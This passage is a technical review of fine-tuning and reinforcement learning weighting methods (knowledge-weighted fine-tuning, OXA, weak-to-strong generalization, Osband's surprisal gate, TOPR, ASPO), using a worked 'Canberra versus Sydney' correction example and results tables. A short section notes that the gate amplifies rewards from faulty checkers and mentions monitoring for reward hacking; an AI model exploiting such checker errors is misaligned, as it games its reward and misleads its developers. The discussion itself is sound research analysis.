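The best argument for leaving out improbable examples concerns correctly labeled ones. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of examples that taught it new facts. The model learned those examples much more slowly than ones that agreed with what it knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate, or make up false answers, rose linearly. The researchers conclude that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

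*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two explanations from later work. The first is that a model trained to give answers it did not know may do the same with other questions it cannot answer. The second is that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts. If so, a model that has just learned "Canberra" might start giving it as the capital of other countries.

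These results do not show that developers should leave out corrections of confident errors. Studies in this area usually classify a fact as unknown if the model fails to produce the right answer. That category includes both questions for which no answer has a high probability and questions for which the model gives a high probability to a wrong answer, such as "Sydney". Training on the first kind teaches the model to give an answer when it should respond "I don't know". On the second kind, the model was already giving a false answer, and leaving out the example preserves that error.

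*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) proposes a compromise called knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. Before training, the model answers each question five times, and a second model judges the answers. If the model is right k times out of five, the example gets the weight

w = (k + 1)/6

When k is zero, the researchers also add a special token meaning "I don't know" after the right answer, which teaches the model to express doubt about it. A model that says "Canberra" once in a thousand tries would almost certainly score zero, so the example would get a weight of one sixth. In the two-answer calculation, the correction then takes about 47 units of time, six times as long as under the standard loss but far less than the 1,013 units under a weight of p.

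The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on general, medical and science questions. All figures are percentages, and the last four rows give accuracy.

| | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with no right answer in five tries | 47.7 | 67.3 | 14.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 31.0 | 20.4 | 62.7 |
| Training only on facts the model knows | 29.5 | 17.2 | 63.9 |
| Knowledge weights without the added token | 30.5 | 21.1 | 65.9 |
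| Knowledge weights with the added token | 29.8 | 18.5 | 62.6 |

Leaving out the unknown facts lowered accuracy most on MedQA, which had the most of them, and raised it slightly on SciQ, which had few. Weighting these facts at one sixth avoided the loss on MedQA and gave the best average accuracy. The added token lowered accuracy but made the model better at signalling when it might be wrong. On HaluEval, 92 percent of the answers it marked as uncertain were wrong. It marked only 11 percent of its right answers as uncertain, compared with 22 percent when all examples had equal weight and 26 percent when the weights favoured unknown facts.

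The weights do not distinguish confident errors from ignorance. Five answers of "Sydney" and five different wrong cities both score zero, although only the first pattern suggests an entrenched error. The weighting could separate the two cases using the same samples if it also took into account how often the wrong answers agree.

### Training on surprising solutions and against confident errors

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces OXA, a method that prepares a model for reinforcement learning and reverses the usual preference for likely examples. OXA uses ordinary fine-tuning on correct teacher solutions to which the model assigns a low probability. It also lowers the probability of the model's own wrong solutions, selecting those the model finds most probable.

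For the first objective, they started with 2.6 million solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and discarded those that failed an automatic check, leaving nearly 2 million. From these they chose 50,000 with high perplexities spread around a target value, so that the hardest examples would not dominate. Among solutions of similar perplexity, they preferred longer ones.

For the second objective, Mu and colleagues apply the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), to each token of a wrong solution. This loss pushes the token's logit by −p, so the push is strongest when the model is most confident in the token. In the Canberra example, the push on "Sydney" is −0.97, about 32 times as strong as the −0.03 from a reinforcement learning penalty with an advantage of −1. But most of what "Sydney" loses still goes to "Melbourne" (+0.94), and "Canberra" receives only +0.03. Mu and colleagues also multiply the loss by 0.0001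 to keep training stable.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Fine-tuning data | 1.5B | 1.5B after reinforcement learning | 7B | 7B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable solutions | 18.1 | 19.4 | 30.4 | 33.5 |
| Random solutions | 20.2 | 22.7 | 35.7 | 37.8 |
| OXA, first objective only | 26.2 | 28.4 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
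| OXA, both objectives | 25.6 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 41.3 |

Nearly all the gain came from training on improbable but correct solutions. The second objective slightly lowered accuracy after fine-tuning and made little difference after reinforcement learning. Length does not explain the gain, since long low-perplexity solutions did only slightly better than other low-perplexity ones.

These results seem to contradict GRAPE and conflict with Dang and colleagues' finding that small students need familiar solutions, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained the most here. Mu and colleagues trained for six passes, which gives a model more time to learn from improbable text. They also chose among solutions to different problems, so their selection may have favoured harder problems, whereas GRAPE compares responses to the same instruction. In both cases, checking the answers made the choice safer,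 because an improbable solution is much more likely to contain something the model needs to learn once a checker has removed most of the wrong answers.

### When the supervisor knows less than the student

Sometimes the labels are less reliable than the model. People may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do, and Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a stand-in for that situation, using models from the GPT-4 family. They fine-tune a small model on true labels and let it label new examples. A much larger model, the student, then trains on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also train the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

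share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half the gap.

With ordinary fine-tuning, students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language tasks, they recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40 percent when the two models were close in size and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. They usually recovered only about 10 percent when learning to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

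The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. To reduce this, Burns and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the label disagrees. The result is the same as training on a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as a definite yes or no, with the threshold set so that half of each batch counts as yes. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

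This raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It made results slightly worse for smaller students and did not help on some datasets. The rule for setting the threshold is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. Burns and colleagues also tried the family of losses from Zhang and Sabuncu, which gives less weight to improbable labels, and found no improvement over the standard loss. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60 percent of the labels were right, but not when 70 to 80 percent were.

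The confidence term can prevent a correction as well as delay it. Suppose a student choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney" gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.001, and its supervisor supplies the correct label. With α at 0.75, the target for "Canberra" is 0.25. Training raises the probability towards 0.25 and would lower it if it went higher, so the student keeps answering "Sydney" however often the example is repeated. The label can change the student's answer only while α is below one half, which is roughly the first 13 percent of the run. After that, only training on other examples can change it. As with other gates, the term does more good than harm only on topics where the student errs less often than the supervisor.

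Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor, separately for right and wrong labels. The confidence term reduced agreement mainly on the wrong labels, as they had hoped. But most of the right labels probably matched what a strong student would have said anyway. A test for lost corrections would need to be limited to questions that the student originally got wrong and the supervisor got right.

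The setting may also make the method look better than it is. As Burns and colleagues note, the student had probably seen much of the relevant information in pretraining, so its own answers were a good guide. Its knowledge may be a worse guide to what people want from it, and on those questions a supervisor's disagreement is more likely to be a correction.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested the confidence term with GPT-2 models on data about harmless answers and found only a slight improvement. It used an α of 0.2, at which the target for "Canberra" would be 0.8 and the correction could still succeed. Reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the student's and the supervisor's probabilities in the loss, consistently did better than standard cross-entropy. In the two-answer calculation, however, it brings back the factor p(1 − p). With a supervisor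 that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, the correction takes about 460 units of time, compared with about 9 under the standard loss.

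## Gates that treat surprising successes and surprising failures differently

A model can usually learn more from an improbable answer that earns a reward than from one that fails, because it already rarely gives the failing answer. A weight based only on the model's probability cannot discount the failure without also discounting the success, so several recent reinforcement learning methods use the sign of the advantage to distinguish them. This removes most of the delay in learning a correct answer when someone else supplies it and the reward is accurate, but it helps little when the model has to find the answer by sampling.

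### Advantage times surprisal

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, multiplies each update by

w = σ(A·s/η)

where A is the advantage, s is the surprisal of the sampled action, σ is the sigmoid function and η is a setting that is normally 1. Osband calls the product A·s "delight". For an action with a probability of 0.001, an advantage of +0.5 gives a weight of 0.97, and an advantage of −0.5 gives 0.03. Common actions have little surprisal, so their weight stays near one half whether they succeed or fail.

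The table applies this to the Canberra example. The last two columns show the push on the logit of the wrong favourite, "Sydney".

| Sampled answer | Advantage | Weight | Push on "Sydney" without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +0.5 | 0.97 | −0.485 | −0.470 |
| Melbourne | −0.5 | 0.15 | +0.485 | +0.071 |
| Sydney | −0.5 | 0.50 | −0.015 | −0.007 |

Penalising "Melbourne" makes "Sydney" more likely, so penalising a surprising failure can reinforce a confident error. The gate removes 85 percent of that effect. The penalty on "Sydney" itself keeps half its weight, but it was tiny to begin with, so nearly all of the correction has to come from examples of "Canberra".

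### Why the weight needs the sign

*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026), the revised version of *Delightful Distributed Policy Gradient*, analyses the gate on a choice among three or more actions, only one of which is correct. The advantage is +0.5 for the correct action and −0.5 for the others. Most of the data comes from the learner's own policy, but a share ρ comes from another distribution, such as an old version of the model or a faulty worker.

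The update from a failure has one part along the direction that changes the expected reward fastest and a perpendicular part that acts as noise. Without a gate, the noise from the contaminated data does not fade as the learner improves if the data keeps including at least two different wrong actions. Osband proves that the gate with η = 1 multiplies each wrong action's contribution to the average squared noise by at most that action's probability. A wrong action with probability 0.001 therefore contributes at most a thousandth of what it would without the gate.

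A second proposition applies to any weight q(p) that depends only on the learner's probability p for the action. If q goes to zero as p does, it suppresses updates from rare successes as well as rare failures. If q stays above some positive level, rare failures keep adding noise. The weight p used in Dynamic Fine-Tuning has the first problem, and a constant weight of 1 has the second. Osband's gate avoids both because its weight approaches 1 for rare successes and 0 for rare failures.

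The proof is almost immediate, and its scope is narrow. It does not cover importance ratios, which also depend on the behaviour policy. An earlier version of the paper extended the claim to exact importance weights, but the revised version states that these recover the on-policy gradient on average. The theory also does not show that every penalty on a rare action is wasted. Osband notes that near the optimum such a penalty can move probability towards the correct action. This happens because the model already favours that action. If the model were confidently wrong, the penalty would move probability towards its error.

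### How much faster a correction becomes

In the two-answer calculation, suppose "Canberra" earns a reward of 1 and "Sydney" earns 0, with no baseline. If the model samples its own answers, the average weight on the push is p/(1 + p) with the gate and p without it. Raising the probability of "Canberra" from 0.001 to 0.5 then takes 1,021 units of time with the gate and 1,013 without it. The gate cannot help here because its weight never exceeds 1, and ordinary policy gradient already gives a sampled success a weight of 1.

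If a teacher instead supplies "Canberra" 90 percent of the time, the correction takes about 10 units with the gate, compared with 1,013 under exact importance weighting.

The gate does shift effort toward harder questions. Its average update maximises log(1 + p) instead of p, which gives hard questions up to twice their usual share relative to nearly solved ones. In Osband's test on handwritten digits, where the network was told only whether each guess was right, the gate closed roughly half the gap between policy gradient and supervised training on the true labels. This twofold increase is useful but small compared with a thousandfold discount.

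Mei and Osband study how the gate helps a policy escape from a confident error. For the version with η close to zero, which drops every penalty, they prove that a policy near a wrong answer either leaves that region or makes the best action at least as probable as its favourite within

4K/(Δ·ε₀) × ln(π(favourite)/π(best))

Here K is the number of actions, Δ is the best action's lead in reward over the favourite, and ε₀ is the total probability of everything except the favourite. The paper describes the bound as logarithmic, but ε₀ is also in the denominator. With only two answers, ε₀ is the right answer's probability, so the bound is no better than the 1/p0 of ordinary policy gradient. The theorem also requires the best action to start with a probability of at least ε₀/K. In the "Canberra" example that minimum is 0.01, and "Canberra" starts at 0.001.

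Their experiment is more encouraging than the bound. They trained a digit classifier to give the same digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it for 10,000 steps on rewards for its own guesses. With the gate, the final error was about the same however long the bad training had lasted, whereas with ordinary policy gradient it rose steadily as the bad training got longer. The chosen digit was right for roughly a tenth of the images, and all the images shared one network, so the classifier had more to learn from than a model with a single isolated false belief would.

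The same paper gives a case in which the gate blocks the correction. Two situations are equally likely, and one shared parameter sets the probability p of an action in both. The action earns +10 in one situation and −100 in the other, while doing nothing earns 0. Without the gate, policy gradient correctly drives p to zero. The gate almost eliminates the penalty because the action is both improbable and harmful, so training settles at p = 0.116, where rare but costly failures bring the average reward to about −5.2. Osband recommends keeping advantages around 1 in size, but dividing these rewards by 100 would still leave p at about 0.037.

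### Data from old and faulty workers

Osband's main experiments test whether the gate helps when the data no longer matches the learner. In the digit task, the guesses came from a copy of the network that was 1,000 steps behind. After 10,000 steps, the error was 90 percent with no correction, the same as random guessing. It was about 8 percent with exact importance weights and 2 percent with the gate, which did not use the older copy's probabilities.

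Much of the gate's benefit may come from ignoring failures rather than from surprisal. When Osband removed the baseline, wrong guesses had an advantage of zero and no longer affected training. Uncorrected training then did about as well as the gate and better than exact importance weighting.

The other tests use token reversal, in which a transformer with about 100,000 parameters has to output a sequence backwards. By default, the sequence has ten tokens from a vocabulary of two, and the reward is the fraction of tokens the model gets right before its first mistake. Osband compared the gate with importance-weighted policy gradient, PPO and PMPO. PMPO separates successes from failures but ignores surprisal.

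- With old data, the gate reached nearly zero error when workers used versions up to 30 steps old, while the other methods' errors were about ten times as high. Even with versions up to 100 steps old, it beat every other method at a delay of one step.
- When the workers' probabilities differed persistently from the learner's, the gate's error was below 1 percent and every other method's was above 30 percent.
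- With faulty workers or corrupted rewards, the gate again beat the other methods. Osband tuned them all at a fault rate of 0.3 percent and a corruption rate of 1 percent.
- In the rare-discovery test, only a perfect five-token answer earned a positive reward, and partial progress earned a penalty. Osband occasionally inserted perfect answers from outside. When these made up 1 percent of the data or less, only the gate led to meaningful progress.

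The last test most resembles a correction, since the right answer is improbable and comes from somewhere else. When Osband combined old data, faults, corrupted rewards and rare discoveries, the gate solved sequences of about 13 tokens, compared with 8 for PMPO, 5 for PPO and 3.5 for importance-weighted policy gradient. A length counted as solved after a single perfect reversal. PMPO's lower score suggests that using surprisal helps more than using the sign alone.

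### When the reward is wrong

The gate amplifies rewards for unlikely answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Suppose a model correctly gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.999, and a faulty checker rewards "Sydney", which has a probability of 0.001. With an advantage of +0.5, the mistake gets a weight of 0.97. If the checker instead penalises a rare correct answer, the update makes that answer less likely, but its weight is only 0.03.

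This makes the gate sensitive to small error rates in the checker. With advantages of ±0.5, examples of a wrong answer to which the learner gives probability 0.001 raise that answer's logit on average if the checker wrongly approves more than about 3 percent of them. Without the gate, it would have to approve more than half. The danger is greatest when old or faulty workers often produce such answers, because the learner then sees many examples of an answer it would rarely choose.

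*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) describes a related problem with random rewards. One option always pays $1, and a slot machine pays $50 once in a hundred tries, or $0.50 on average. When a learner has almost stopped using the machine, a payout is very surprising, so the gate gives that example nearly full weight. In the digit task, Osband added random noise to the reward whenever the network guessed "0". The gate's performance collapsed when the noise had a standard deviation of about 1, while policy gradient got worse gradually.

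The same paper introduces a hard version that trains only on the examples with the highest delight. Training on the top 3 percent was enough to learn faster than ordinary policy gradient on the digits. Late in training, the examples it kept were mostly correct guesses that the network was still unsure about. The smooth gate gives confident mistakes half weight, but the hard version drops them because their delight is negative. The network could still recover if it sampled the right digit, but its confident mistakes no longer provided any correction.

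Osband recommends monitoring high-delight examples for checker errors and reward hacking. This safeguard is practical because the gate singles out the examples that most need checking.

### Truncating only the failures

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, keep the importance ratio for failures but drop it for successes. For an answer with reward R, their method, TOPR, uses the weights

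w = 1 if R ≥ 0

w = min(π/μ, 1) if R < 0

and multiplies the resulting update by R. The ratio applies to the whole answer. The first two rows of the table describe answers that the behaviour policy often gave but the learner rarely would.

| Answer | μ | π | Ratio truncated at 1 | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", rewarded | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 1 |
| An abandoned wrong answer, penalised | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
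| "Sydney", penalised | 0.09 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |

Successes therefore get the same treatment as in ordinary fine-tuning, and a failure the model is confident in keeps its full weight. Failures need a ratio because log π has no lower limit, so training that kept penalising an old wrong answer at full strength could push that answer's log-probability down forever and damage the model. Le Roux and colleagues prove that their objective has an upper limit only if the weight on failures can fall to zero.

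In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems and was then trained on all of them without generating more. Training without ratios helped at first but later produced mostly invalid answers. PPO stalled because most solutions soon left its clipping range. TOPR reached the highest accuracy, ahead of DPO. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but clearly less accurate, so the failures contained useful information.

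Giving successes full weight makes TOPR more robust than truncating both sides when good examples are scarce. When successes had little influence in the training set, the symmetric method lost accuracy that TOPR recovered. When they had more influence, the two methods performed almost equally, and the symmetric one had a slightly higher peak. But all these solutions came from the model's own starting version, so the experiment did not test teacher answers that had very low probability under the model.

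A ratio computed over the whole answer also shrinks quickly as answers get longer. If each of 200 tokens has become 2 percent less probable, the ratio is 0.018. A long answer containing a confident mistake can therefore lose nearly all of its penalty, even if the model still makes the mistake.

### Reversing the ratio for successes

*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* goes further with a method called ASPO, which turns the ratio upside down for successful tokens. With r = π/μ, the weights before any limits are

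w = 1/r if A > 0

w = r if A < 0

If the probability of a successful token has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 since the model generated it, the usual weight is 1/9 and ASPO's is 9. ASPO caps very large weights without cancelling the update, and it keeps the ordinary clipping rule.

Reversing the ratio corrects a discount on tokens that have recently lost probability, not on tokens that were always improbable. When the model has just sampled "Canberra" with probability 0.001, the ratio r is 1 and both methods give the token the same weight. The reversal would matter much more for a teacher's answers, but the experiments used the model's own.

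The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ASPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 61.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.3 | 68.8 | 71.8 |

On programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6 percent with ASPO and 38.7 percent with GRPO. Entropy fell more slowly with ASPO, but rewards also rose slightly more slowly early in training.

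Part of the improvement seems to come from removing the usual weighting of successes, even without reversing it. Setting every ratio to 1 gave about the same final accuracy as GRPO, with smoother training. Replacing each token's ratio with the average for its answer, in successful answers only, improved accuracy, though less than ASPO did.

### Evidence from larger models

Osband's gate itself has less support at this scale. The TOPR and ASPO experiments support treating successes and failures differently, but they did not test a weight based on surprisal. Osband also tested the gate on 28 simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid run, and it matched or beat the best of the main competing methods on most of them. But Osband calls its performance in large-model training the central open question.

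*ASymPO* (2026) comes closer, because it trains language models on delayed data without using the behaviour policy's probabilities. In one of the methods it compares, a coefficient sets the weight of failures. Training collapsed when failures counted as much as successes, and performance was weak when they did not count at all. ASymPO sets the balance automatically for each answer, and its training stayed stable. These results favour keeping some of the signal from failures over dropping it all, which Osband's gate does when η is close to zero.

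Two other findings cast doubt on which failures Osband's gate keeps. Qi and colleagues found that the model learned faster early on when they let it suppress improbable tokens in wrong answers more freely. Osband's gate would discount the penalties on those tokens. It also keeps about half the weight of penalties on probable answers, which Zhang and colleagues found harmful. When their gate blocked these penalties only some of the time, letting even a small fraction through led to collapse, and letting more through led to it sooner. Halving the weight of such penalties may therefore not be enough to keep training stable. Neither experiment tested Osband's gate, but both suggest that results on small tasks may not carry over to long answers.

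### Demonstrations have no sign

Ordinary fine-tuning data does not record whether an answer succeeded. If a developer treats every demonstration as a success with an advantage of 1, Osband's weight becomes 1/(1 + p). For "Canberra" at p = 0.001, the weight is 0.999, and the two-answer correction takes 8.9 units of time, not much longer than the 7.9 it takes under the standard loss. But a mislabelled "Sydney" at the same probability also gets 0.999, so the weight provides almost no protection against wrong labels.

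To tell correct improbable answers from incorrect ones, the developer needs evidence from outside the model. A checker can supply it for mathematics and code. For factual answers, the evidence could be agreement between independent annotators or a source's error rate on a verified sample. The developer can then give full weight to improbable answers from reliable sources and keep weighting the rest by their probability.
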